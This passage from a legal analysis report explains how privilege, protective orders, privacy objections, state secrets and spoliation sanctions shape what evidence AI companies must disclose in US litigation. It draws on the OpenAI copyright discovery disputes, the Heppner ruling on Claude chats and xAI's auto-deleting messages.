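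| Trade secrets | Valuable information that the company keeps secret | The company | Relevance and need, usually with a protective order |
| Privacy | Personal information about users or staff | The company or the people concerned | Relevance that outweighs the intrusion, usually with safeguards |
| State secrets | Information whose disclosure would endanger national security | Only the federal government | Nothing, once a judge accepts the claim |

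The company first decides what to withhold on any of the five grounds, and a judge settles disputes. When it withholds documents as privileged, it must describe them, normally in a privilege log that lists each document's date, author, recipients and general subject. The opponent must decide from those entries which claims to challenge. The judge can then read the disputed documents in private (*in camera* review).

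### Legal advice and internal investigations

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that were made for the purpose of legal advice, intended to be confidential, and kept confidential. It does not cover the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers sent managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the answers. The Supreme Court let Upjohn withhold them but noted that the agency could question the managers itself.

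An executive cannot make a transcript privileged by forwarding it to a lawyer. The company would still have to produce the prompts, the access grants and the code history. It could withhold the executive's email asking the lawyer whether the project was legal, and the lawyer's reply.

Companies often hire a law firm to investigate suspected misconduct, and the firm's interviews and reports are usually privileged too. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that privilege applies if obtaining legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the investigation. Another court took a similar view in *In re FirstEnergy* (2025), protecting investigations that an Ohio utility had commissioned after a bribery scandal, even though the utility also used the results for business decisions. An AI company's opponent in a lawsuit may therefore never see the fullest account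 of an incident.

A company can lose this protection by relying on the investigation in court. If the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired were to sue, and the company defended the dismissals by citing its investigation's findings, it would probably have to show how it reached those findings.

Sharing the results with outsiders can have the same effect. *How Sausage Is Made* (2021), an article in a New York bar journal, describes an investigation of the coatings maker RPM by the law firm Jones Day. The firm's lawyers drafted memoranda of 19 interviews, updated RPM's auditor during the investigation, and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission an oral summary under an agreement that this would not waive any protection. In February 2020 a judge still ordered RPM to hand over the memoranda. An AI company that shares its lawyers' findings with an outside evaluator might run the same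 risk, so the lawyers have a reason to advise against it.

The work product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can obtain the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no other practical way to get the equivalent. If an investigator's notes described a log that the company had since deleted, the opponent would have a good argument for seeing the notes.

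### Why OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2

The most important privilege dispute at an AI company so far concerns OpenAI's deletion of two training datasets. According to Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2018. OpenAI made the datasets, Books1 and Books2, from these books and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, about a year before authors began suing it. According to the *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI’s Objection* (2025), these are the only training datasets OpenAI has deleted.

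The authors wanted to know why. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed, so evidence that OpenAI had knowingly broken the law could cost it billions of dollars.

In a March 2024 letter, OpenAI's lawyers first attributed the deletion to the datasets' "non-use". They repeated this reason to the court in April. In January 2025, the authors questioned Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer who testified as OpenAI's corporate representative. OpenAI's counsel told him not to explain the deletion because the company had consulted lawyers about it. In May, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Wang that it was not blocking questions about non-use. In June, three days after the authors asked for testimony on every reason, "including 'non-use'", OpenAI replaced the 2024 letters with versions that omitted the phrase. By the end of July, its position was that every reason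 for the deletion was privileged.

Wang first considered messages that OpenAI had withheld entirely. On 1 October 2025 she rejected its privilege claims over most of the disputed documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). One was a Slack conversation between ten people about deleting LibGen. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes her finding that most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". A lawyer's presence in the channel did not make the messages privileged.

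Wang attributed only one contribution to counsel, Jason Kwon's renaming of the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", and ruled that it was not privileged either. Whatever Kwon's reason, the new name is harder for an opponent to find with search terms. The episode suggests that outsiders should not take a privilege log at face value, since OpenAI had withheld the whole conversation until a judge read it.

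On 24 November Wang went much further and ruled that OpenAI had waived any privilege over its reasons for the deletion. She assumed that the reasons were privileged, although she thought that claim "strains credulity", according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). She ordered OpenAI to produce all its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about those reasons, along with the references to LibGen that it had redacted as privileged. Each of the lawyers involved would also have to testify for two hours. From what she had already read, she considered the communications "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

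OpenAI objected, and Wang paused the production. At a hearing in January 2026, District Judge Stein called the company's wavering "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). On 6 February he nevertheless set aside Wang's order and rejected all three of her grounds for finding a waiver.

### Why the waiver theories failed

Under Wang's partial-disclosure theory, if every reason for the deletion was privileged, as OpenAI claimed, then OpenAI had revealed a privileged reason when it wrote "due to their non-use", and it could not reveal one reason and withhold the rest. OpenAI (2025) replied that non-use was only the background to its decision, and that even if the letters had revealed something privileged, Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excuses an accidental disclosure that the holder of the privilege promptly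 corrects. The author plaintiffs pointed out that OpenAI had left the letters uncorrected for 15 months.

Stein did not need to apply Rule 502 because the phrase contained no legal advice, so OpenAI had disclosed nothing privileged and waived no privilege. This is a sound reading of the law, but it lets a company give an innocent-sounding explanation and then refuse to discuss any other. OpenAI's explanation is also disputed. Trinh testified that he knew of no other use of the datasets at the time, while the class plaintiffs assert in their memorandum that the datasets were still in use.

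Wang had also found that OpenAI's privilege claims were a "moving target". Stein disagreed because OpenAI had always claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers about the deletion, and had never claimed it over the statements about non-use. He called OpenAI's assertion that there were no non-privileged reasons for the deletion "inartful", and said its counsel had improperly stopped Trinh from answering a question about non-privileged facts. But he considered this milder than the conduct in earlier waiver cases, such as one where a party switched from one kind of privilege to another when its legal arguments changed. His ruling was fairly generous to OpenAI, since it imposed no penalty for withholding an answer the authors were entitled to.

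Wang's broadest theory was that OpenAI claimed good faith by denying wilful infringement, and could not do so while withholding evidence about its state of mind. Stein held that this was wrong in law because the authors have to prove wilfulness, and OpenAI can deny it without saying anything about what it believed. Under *In re County of Erie* (2008), a party puts legal advice at issue only by relying on it.

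Copyright law also treats innocence and wilfulness as separate questions. A court can cut damages to as little as $200 per work if the defendant proves that it infringed innocently, but a defendant might fail to prove this even when the plaintiff fails to prove wilfulness. If Wang's theory had been upheld, any plaintiff could have obtained a company's legal advice by alleging wilfulness and waiting for the company to deny it.

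To keep the privilege, OpenAI promised not to present a good-faith defence, and Stein warned that the company would waive the privilege if its employees testified that they had believed their conduct was lawful. Elon Musk faced the same choice in a shareholder suit over his purchases of Twitter stock. He and his co-defendants said they would argue that they had acted in good faith after consulting lawyers, and in October 2025 another New York judge found that they had waived the privilege.

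### The crime-fraud exception

A client who uses a lawyer's services to commit or conceal a crime or fraud cannot keep the communications secret, even if the lawyer suspected nothing. In New York's federal courts, the opponent must show probable cause to believe that the particular communication furthered the crime or fraud, and that the client meant it to facilitate or conceal the wrongdoing.

The authors argued that OpenAI had deleted the books to cover up criminal piracy and destroy evidence. Wang read a sample of the documents in private and refused to apply the exception. She reasoned that the communications could not have furthered the downloading because they came after it, and that deleting data amid legal uncertainty was not enough to show wrongful destruction. Stein upheld this part of her ruling, noting that OpenAI had recovered copies of the datasets and given them to the authors,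 who say the copies are incomplete.

The timing argument is not decisive by itself, because concealing a crime necessarily comes after it. The authors' main difficulty was showing what OpenAI had intended. The deletion also has a plausible innocent explanation. Chat GPT Is Eating the World points out that another judge, William Alsup, later faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library instead of deleting them. His ruling came in 2025, too late to have guided OpenAI, but it makes deletion look less suspicious.

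Courts do sometimes apply the crime-fraud exception. In 2022 a California judge ordered John Eastman, a lawyer for Donald Trump, to give some of his emails to congressional investigators. Law360's *Revisiting The Crime Fraud Exception After Key Trump Cases* (2024) reports that prosecutors later relied on the documents in an indictment of Trump. A magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York found in *United States of America v. Lax et al* (2022) that privilege over five emails had been waived and that the defendant's communications with a law firm involved a crime or fraud. But one intellectual property lawyer told Bloomberg Law, in *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*, that he had never seen anyone invoke the exception in a copyright case.

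### Executives who involve lawyers early

Despite the privilege, the authors suing OpenAI found out who had downloaded the books, who had discussed the deletion and how staff had carried it out. They also kept the Slack messages from the October order. But Trinh testified that lawyers had "led" the discussion, and an employee, Long Ouyang, testified that an in-house lawyer had told him to delete the datasets but had not said why. He assumed the reason was copyright.

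A senior insider could use the same arrangement. Suppose an executive asks the company's lawyers whether he may keep agent logs for less time, and a lawyer then orders the change. An opponent could discover who made the change and when, but might never see the message that explains the motive. In a case about misuse, motive could distinguish an authorised security test from an attack.

The argument for the crime-fraud exception would be stronger here than it was for the authors if the executive sought help with a planned break-in. Under *United States v. Zolin* (1989), a judge can read the communications privately if the opponent offers enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that they may reveal a crime or fraud. Disclosure requires a stronger showing. But a lawful plan to remove a hostile board would normally fall outside the exception.

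The privilege also belongs to the company, not to the executive. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court let a bankruptcy trustee waive a company's privilege over what its former managers had told its lawyers. A board that dismissed the executive could likewise waive the privilege and hand over all the records it covers. If the executive won control of the company, he would decide whether to waive it.

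Directors and shareholders may be able to obtain privileged records before then. Delaware courts generally let directors see legal advice that the company received during their tenure, unless the board has openly separated their interests from the company's. Shareholders can sometimes obtain privileged material if they show good cause. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court required Walmart to give a pension fund privileged documents about its handling of bribery allegations in Mexico, partly because the fund could not get the information elsewhere.

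### Trade secrets and code review rooms

Trade secrets have less protection than legal advice. If a company shows good cause, a judge can excuse it from revealing a trade secret or restrict how it does so. When the opponent needs the information, judges usually order the company to produce it under restrictions. In 1985 a Delaware federal judge ordered Coca-Cola to disclose its formula to its bottlers' lawyers, but the company refused.

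The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (Wang, 2025) in the authors' cases against OpenAI has three levels of secrecy, which include "Confidential" for ordinary business material and "attorneys' eyes only" for more sensitive material. A company can mark a document "attorneys' eyes only" if showing it to another party would create a substantial risk of serious harm that nothing less restrictive could avoid. The opposing side's lawyers can then usually read the document but cannot show it to their own clients.

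Source code has the strictest rules. Only the opponent's outside lawyers and up to three approved outside experts may inspect it, on an offline computer. They must give five business days' notice and leave their phones outside. The company may watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copies anything. The lawyers and experts may type notes but may not copy code into them. They may also request printouts of no more than 50 consecutive pages.

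These rules would work tolerably well for a few hundred transcripts from an unreleased model, but the experts would need software to screen millions. The order lets visitors ask the company to install search tools, so they could perhaps run an open-weight model on the offline machine. The *Stipulated order re training date inspection protocol* (2025), which covers Microsoft's training data, goes further by requiring Microsoft, if given notice, to make a reasonable effort to let the other side run automated searches around the clock.

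Choosing the experts could be harder, because many of the people best able to interpret a frontier agent's transcripts work for the company's competitors, and the company could reasonably object to showing them its secrets.

The company also chooses the label for each document. An opponent can challenge a label at any time, but has to identify the document, discuss the label with the company and then go to the judge, so many excessive labels probably stay in place. While a label is in place, lawyers who find evidence of misuse in the document cannot simply take it to a newspaper or a regulator. In *Martindell v. ITT* (1979), the appeals court that covers New York made it hard even for the government to obtain testimony a witness had given in reliance on a protective order. Several other appeals courts let a grand jury subpoena override such an order.

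### Privacy as an objection

Federal law has no general privilege for private information. A judge weighs the intrusion against the value of the evidence, and usually favors disclosure when a protective order is in place. In the leading example, OpenAI tried and failed to withhold most of the 20 million ChatGPT logs. Matthew Sag, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), called OpenAI's objection reasonable as a public relations reaction but not as a legal one.

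Privacy depends mainly on how the other side handles the data. OpenAI says it provided the logs under controls designed to stop The Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. Ryan Kriger, a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that he couldn't imagine the newspapers' lawyers trying to identify anyone.

Privacy is a stronger ground for withholding records in California's state courts because the state constitution protects it. But in *Williams v. Superior Court* (2017), the state's supreme court required the objecting party to show a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious intrusion before the judge balances the interests. An objection based on the privacy of an employee's prompts on a company system would often fail that test.

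Kriger also observed that a company that really cared about privacy would collect less data. This is good advice for customers' chats, but a company that applied it to its own staff could cite privacy as the reason for keeping no internal usage records, and a court would then have no such records to consider.

### Are an employee's chats with an AI system privileged?

An executive accused of misconduct may well have asked an AI system about the legal risks. The leading ruling on such conversations is *United States v. Heppner*. Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a former executive of the listed company GWG Holdings, with defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Claude to outline a defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude when they searched his home in November 2025.

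Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors read the documents. Rakoff (2026) explains in *Memorandum* that Claude is not a lawyer, which alone defeats the claim of attorney-client privilege. The exchanges were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude, and he could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed his lawyers' advice into Claude, he had waived the privilege over that advice.

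Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says that Judge Rakoff applied ordinary privilege principles, and that some commentators overstated the ruling by concluding that using AI for legal matters always destroys privilege. Proskauer's *SDNY Addresses Privilege and Work Product Implications* (2026) stresses that Heppner used a consumer version of Claude. Rakoff said that if a lawyer had directed the work, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent.

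Rakoff's reasoning on work product is more open to challenge. He limited the doctrine to material that lawyers prepare or request, and disagreed with a 2021 ruling from the same court. In civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) expressly covers documents that a party prepares for itself in anticipation of litigation. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a ruling that protected AI-assisted work product. An executive who is sued and asks a chatbot for help with the defence might therefore be able to withhold the conversation in a civil case, though not in a criminal one before Rakoff.

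Unlike prompts to consumer Claude, an executive's prompts to an internal model stay inside the company, so Rakoff's point about confidentiality is much weaker. The prompts would still not be communications with a lawyer, and instructions to attack a competitor or hide a project would have nothing to do with legal advice. The executive would have a better argument for withholding them if he or she had arranged for a company lawyer to direct the work, but the lawyer would have to show that the work's real purpose was legal.

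### State secrets and classified work

If a lawsuit involved an AI company's work for the US military, the government could intervene and claim the state secrets privilege. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. No case appears to have tested the privilege at an AI company, so its effect there has to be inferred from older disputes.

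The modern rule on the state secrets privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilian engineers died when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and their widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court ruled that only the government can claim the privilege, and that the head of the responsible department must do so formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The judge should examine the claim more closely when the opponent has a greater need for the evidence, but once the judge accepts the claim, no amount of need can override it.

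The Court upheld the government's claim without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified it decades later, the engineers' families found that it described poor maintenance and revealed little or nothing about the secret equipment. In 2005, a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case.

A successful claim of the state secrets privilege normally removes the evidence and lets the lawsuit continue, but sometimes it ends the lawsuit. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men accused a Boeing subsidiary of planning the flights on which the CIA took them abroad to be tortured. The government intervened, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five because any defence would risk exposing secrets. The company thus avoided a trial through a privilege that only the government can claim. In 2006, a judge refused to dismiss a suit against AT&T over its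 alleged help with government surveillance, partly because officials had already acknowledged some of the surveillance. Congress then gave telephone companies immunity in 2008.

If an executive uses an ordinary commercial system to attack a competitor, the attack should not qualify as a state secret just because the company has a defence contract. A state-secrets claim would be more plausible if the executive had used a model built for an intelligence agency, or if the transcripts revealed capabilities that the military relied on. Some of those records might be stored on classified government networks, where the company could not lawfully release them and the opponent's lawyers could not read them without security clearances.

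The outcome would therefore depend heavily on the government's attitude to the executive. In 2009 the Justice Department adopted an internal policy against using the privilege to conceal violations of the law or prevent embarrassment, but litigants cannot enforce it. If the government valued the executive's project, an agency might be willing to make a weak claim. A judge could reject that claim, but judges usually defer to officials on national security.

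## Deleted or hidden records and the sanctions for them

A company that claims privilege over a document admits that the document exists. If it instead deletes a record, or tells the court that it has no way to find one, its opponent may never learn that the record existed. Judges can punish spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep, and the harshest penalties can decide a lawsuit. Judges seldom impose those penalties, mainly because the opponent usually has to prove intent.

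### What a judge can do and what the opponent must prove

| Power | Trigger | State of mind | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 37(b) | Disobeying a discovery order | Negligence can be enough, but the harshest penalties generally need wilfulness, bad faith or fault | The judge treats facts as proved, bars evidence or arguments, finds contempt, or enters judgment for the opponent |
| Rule 37(e)(1) | Loss of electronic records that harms the opponent's case | Failure to take reasonable steps | Measures that cure the harm, and nothing beyond that |
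| Rule 37(e)(2) | Loss of electronic records | Intent to deprive the opponent of them in the litigation | The judge or jury presumes that the records were unfavourable, or the company loses outright |
| Inherent authority | Abuse of the court process | Normally bad faith | Legal costs; in extreme cases, loss of the case |
| Criminal obstruction | Destroying or hiding records to impede a federal case or investigation | Criminal intent, proved beyond reasonable doubt | Fines and prison, up to 20 years under the main statutes |

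Sanctions are much easier to win when a company has disobeyed a court order. Under Rule 37(b), the opponent has to show only that the order existed and that the company disobeyed it, and the judge then chooses a penalty to fit the violation. Judges in New York consider how wilful the disobedience was, how long it lasted, whether the court had warned the company, and whether a milder penalty would work. The company normally also pays the resulting legal costs, as it does when it loses a motion to compel.

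Without an order, Rule 37(e) applies to electronic records, and the opponent has more to prove. It must show that the company had a duty to preserve the records, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the records cannot be restored or replaced. An email that survives in the recipient's inbox does not count as lost. If the loss harmed the opponent's case, the judge can remedy the harm, for example by letting the jury hear about the loss. In *Medcenter Holdings v. WebMD* (2024), a New York judge barred a publisher from using evidence derived from a database it had failed to preserve.

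A party that carelessly loses electronic records no longer risks the sanction its opponents most want, an instruction telling the jury to presume that the records were damaging. Under *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), federal judges in New York could give that instruction when a party had merely been negligent. The 2015 version of Rule 37(e) ended this for electronic records, and the appeals court that covers New York confirmed the change in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). In that case, a man who accused police officers of excessive force wanted the jury to hold some missing video against them. The court ruled that even gross negligence was not enough, and that he had to show that somebody more likely than not intended to deprive him of the video.

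The 2015 rule is based on the idea that records lost by accident might have helped either side, so their loss isn't evidence of what they contained. It was also meant to stop companies from hoarding data for fear of sanctions. Both reasons are sensible, but the rule also benefits a company that deletes everything automatically and is careful never to discuss why, because its opponent has to infer intent from circumstances such as timing.

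A party that destroys records can lose its case without a trial. WeRide sued a self-driving car firm that it accused of taking its code. The firm left a 90-day email deletion setting running after WeRide sued, and it also wiped laptops. After the judge issued an injunction, the firm's staff moved to an app with disappearing messages. In 2020 Judge Davila, who is now hearing Apple's suit against OpenAI, struck out the main defendants' answers to the complaint, so they lost without a trial.

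Judges also have inherent authority to punish people who abuse the court process. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a television station's owner to pay nearly $1 million towards his opponent's legal costs after a campaign of delay and false filings. Under the official notes to Rule 37(e), judges should not use this authority to get around the rule's limits on sanctions for lost data. They can still use it against someone who misleads the court about data a company has.

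These civil penalties fall mainly on the parties to the lawsuit and their lawyers, which is a problem when the wrongdoer is an insider. If a competitor sued an AI company over an executive's break-in and the executive had wiped the logs, the adverse presumption would apply to the company. The executive might face no penalty unless the competitor had sued him too. If he had been plotting against the company's board, the company could be penalized even though he had wronged it as well.

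### Criminal obstruction

Under 18 U.S.C. 1512(c), an individual commits a crime by corruptly destroying or concealing a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, which includes a civil case in federal court. The case need not have started, but the person must have foreseen it. Section 1519 makes it a crime to destroy records to impede a federal agency's investigation, even one that the person only expects. Congress added section 1519 in 2002 after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the staff knew they were doing wrong.

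Prosecutors rarely bring charges over discovery in a private lawsuit, and a private plaintiff can't force them to. They are more willing when somebody deceives the government. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, learned in 2016 that hackers had taken data on some 57 million people. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 under its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements stating falsely that they had taken no data. Sullivan ran the team that would ordinarily have reported such an incident, so the concealment lasted until new management found out in 2017 and told the public. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022, and he received three years' probation.

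### Project Giraffe and the two depositions

The most serious accusations of this kind against an AI company come from the copyright case in New York, and many of them concern an internal OpenAI programme called Project Giraffe. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI began the programme in May 2022, before it launched ChatGPT, and used it to build a filter that could stop models from repeating copyrighted text nearly word for word. Staff collected tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations to test how the system behaved.

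The publishers' lawyers found the name Giraffe in a list of search terms that OpenAI emailed them in June 2024. They asked about Giraffe datasets in February 2025, and in June 2025 they asked whether one dataset had been part of OpenAI's analysis of regurgitation. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the publishers' lawyers had requested the dataset because they believed it contained such an analysis of real conversations, and that this belief "was mistaken".

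Vinnie Monaco, the OpenAI representative whom Wang found poorly prepared, had worked on Giraffe. He testified on 27 January 2026, and Wang explained her finding that April in *Opinion & Order Re* (Wang, 2026). Monaco had spent two to five hours preparing and had spoken only to lawyers. He had reviewed the project's meeting notes but could name only three colleagues on the project besides its lawyers, and said he would have to go back to the notes to name more. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times.

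Judge Wang made these findings after watching the video, but she did not find that OpenAI had set out to conceal Giraffe. She wrote that it was unclear whether Monaco had prepared too little, prepared in the wrong way or misunderstood what the rule required.

A company also takes a risk when its representative claims not to know something. The representative's answers bind the company, so a court can hold it to that lack of knowledge at trial if it prepared the witness properly, or order more testimony if it did not. OpenAI agreed to 3.5 more hours of testimony from Monaco, and Wang left open the possibility of another 2.5 hours at OpenAI's expense. She postponed any penalty until after that testimony, but warned that she might recommend treating some answers as admissions.

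Monaco testified again on 8 April. The publishers say he admitted that OpenAI had tools for searching its training data and output logs and had used them to look for the publishers' work, and that OpenAI had denied this for two years. The key passages of his testimony are blacked out, so the public has to rely largely on the publishers' description of it.

The publishers probably give the second deposition too much credit. The witness at the first was badly prepared but still told them what to ask for. Three days later they asked the court for a set of 78 million conversations, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it in March, a month before the second deposition. The second seems to have added an explanation of how OpenAI had made the datasets and what its staff had done with them.

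### The publishers' motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 The New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). They had already accused OpenAI of contempt in a letter to Wang, as MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* describes. The table separates their allegations from Wang's statements. Her hearing remarks, which the publishers quote from transcripts, show her thinking at the time but are not rulings.

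| Subject | What the publishers allege | What Wang has said or found | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tools | OpenAI hid them for two years | No finding | Giraffe's analysis answered a different, though closely related, question |
| Deletion after the May 2025 order | OpenAI took no steps to comply | Remark: "an ongoing issue about how and whether" it complied | It put deleted chats in a separate database |
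| The sample of 20 million | OpenAI replaced about 10% of the chosen conversations | No finding | A "processing error" accounts for 731,402 of them |
| Redactions | OpenAI made 19 billion, which ruined the sample | Remarks: "mind boggling", "unusable" | The redactions were "intentionally robust" |
| Monaco's first deposition | OpenAI obstructed it | Finding: he was unprepared, and the objections impeded the questioning | Preparation need only be reasonable and in good faith |

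Two of Monaco's sworn statements could hurt OpenAI most. In May 2025, he declared that its infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large dataset of output logs for specific content. In August, he declared that 20 million records was far more than he had ever run through the company's software for removing personal details. But the publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had already removed such details from a set of 78 million conversations.

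Both statements could still be literally true. The 78 million conversations are about 0.13% of an archive of 60 billion, and a program that tests a filter can't necessarily search everything else. Monaco was also describing only his own work with one particular tool. The publishers dismiss such distinctions as "semantic gamesmanship". Their objection is reasonable, because a judge deciding how large a sample OpenAI could feasibly prepare would have wanted to know that it had already prepared one almost four times as large.

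The claim that OpenAI hid everything for two years is weaker. The publishers knew about Giraffe by name for most of that time. They also cite January 2025 testimony that OpenAI had searched its API logs, soon after The Times sued, for the examples of copying in the newspaper's complaint. In May 2026 OpenAI said that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations on a computer since April 2025. If so, OpenAI spent early 2026 arguing, partly on privacy grounds, against producing data it had already made available, which the publishers say makes no sense.

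The law distinguishes deleting conversations from compressing them, although the motion treats the two as nearly equivalent. OpenAI can decompress an archived conversation, as it did for the sample, so Rule 37(e) would not ordinarily treat that conversation as lost. The conversations OpenAI deleted are a better basis for sanctions. For those deleted before May 2025, the publishers would have to rely on OpenAI's ordinary duty to preserve, because no preservation order existed yet and Wang had refused to issue one that January. They would need to prove intent to get the strongest remedies.

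The publishers can seek sanctions under Rule 37(b) for later deletions, since Wang's preservation order was then in force. They say Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI considered complying, decided that it would be difficult and did nothing. His testimony on this point is redacted, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the agreement the publishers signed in October 2025, which required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside under the order. OpenAI may have complied for some data and not for the rest.

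**The replaced conversations.** The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations they had selected, or 5%, because it had deleted the originals. It replaced another 731,402 because of the processing error. The plaintiffs call this "another 5%", but it is 3.7% of 20 million, so the total is about 9%. Whether the replacements distorted the sample depends on which conversations disappeared. The publishers' expert thinks the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched news articles from the web to answer a question. This would matter because the two older sets, of 78 million and 10 million, contain no such conversations.

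**Redactions.** OpenAI used an AI tool, with extra layers it had added, to black out personal information in the sample it produced on 15 December 2025. At the January hearing, Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per conversation. OpenAI produced a less redacted version a week later, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web domains, the terms they would search for. OpenAI had an honest reason to redact heavily, since it had argued for months that the conversations were private, but a reader can't use a conversation without seeing which newspaper it mentions.

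The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of the publishers' articles, bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, instruct the jury accordingly, and make OpenAI pay the costs. The finding would be the most valuable, since it would replace evidence the publishers have struggled to collect. It would also be generous, given their own side's estimate that at most 0.006% of conversations, or a few million in the whole archive, contained relevant copying. The request for costs is the most likely to succeed, at least for the second deposition, since Wang has already found the first inadequate.

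### The replies and the missing ruling

OpenAI opposed the motion in mid-August. It accused the publishers of attempting an "end run around proving their case", as MLex reports, and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions in American litigation. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and built their request on routine discovery practices.

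This argument has some merit. Large companies often tell a court that a search is impractical and later find a way to do part of it, and both sides in this case had argued over every detail. But spending heavily on discovery does not rebut an accusation of misleading the judge about what was possible. OpenAI's best defence is probably that it disclosed its policy of deleting conversations in early 2024 and that the Giraffe tools could not do what the publishers wanted. An expert could test the claim about the tools.

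Microsoft also opposed the motion, although the publishers seek no penalty against it. It said it could suffer "significant spillover prejudice" (Whitford, 2026, *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker*). The concern is reasonable because jurors who hear that ChatGPT systematically copied articles may hold that against Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, even if it deleted nothing. The judge could tell jurors to apply the finding only to OpenAI, but they might struggle to do so.

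OpenAI also complains about the publishers' candour. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from a machine set up for inspecting training data. OpenAI says in its chronology of the case that The Times had asked for the change that wiped the files and only needed to run its searches again. OpenAI also says there that in autumn 2026 the court granted its motion over a study that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded without disclosing it, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

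Wang asked both sides to propose a briefing schedule by 17 July, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reports. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI's chronology lists none, but it is one party's selective account and ends on 30 October. Wang had already postponed a decision on sanctions in March, according to Bloomberg Law, and again in April.

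If she grants the stronger requests, OpenAI will surely object to Judge Stein, who has overruled her on privilege. But the publishers can quote his 2021 decision in *Fashion Exchange v. Hybrid Promotions*, where he wrote that a court may infer intent from a failure to preserve documents even if the party has a credible explanation.

Smaller penalties may have little effect on a company of OpenAI's size. In a separate dispute over deposition exhibits that OpenAI had not handed over, Wang threatened to fine it $100 a day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. A year of such fines would total $36,500, and the News Plaintiffs value OpenAI at a trillion dollars. If such a threat works, it is because lawyers care about their standing with the judge.

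### xAI and disappearing messages

While OpenAI was defending its deletions in New York, it accused xAI of destroying evidence in a Texas lawsuit over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Its motion of 2 February 2026 concerned Signal and XChat, a service built by Elon Musk's company X. Both can delete messages automatically after a set time.

OpenAI (2026) relied on a sworn declaration from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior leaders communicated about business "almost exclusively" on Signal, and that he and Musk used only Signal and XChat. He said Musk set their messages to disappear within a week. The two discussed xAI's strategy and finances, and how Grok compared with OpenAI's products. He also said that executives made more sensitive information disappear sooner. He did not recall receiving any notice to preserve documents, although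 xAI was already suing OpenAI in another case.

The declaration is detailed and the witness was well placed, but he now works for OpenAI. His statement that Musk chose short settings "to ensure that communications were not preserved" is partly an opinion about Musk's motives. OpenAI could find some outside support in Twitter's 2022 suit against Musk, where a Delaware judge concluded that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete.

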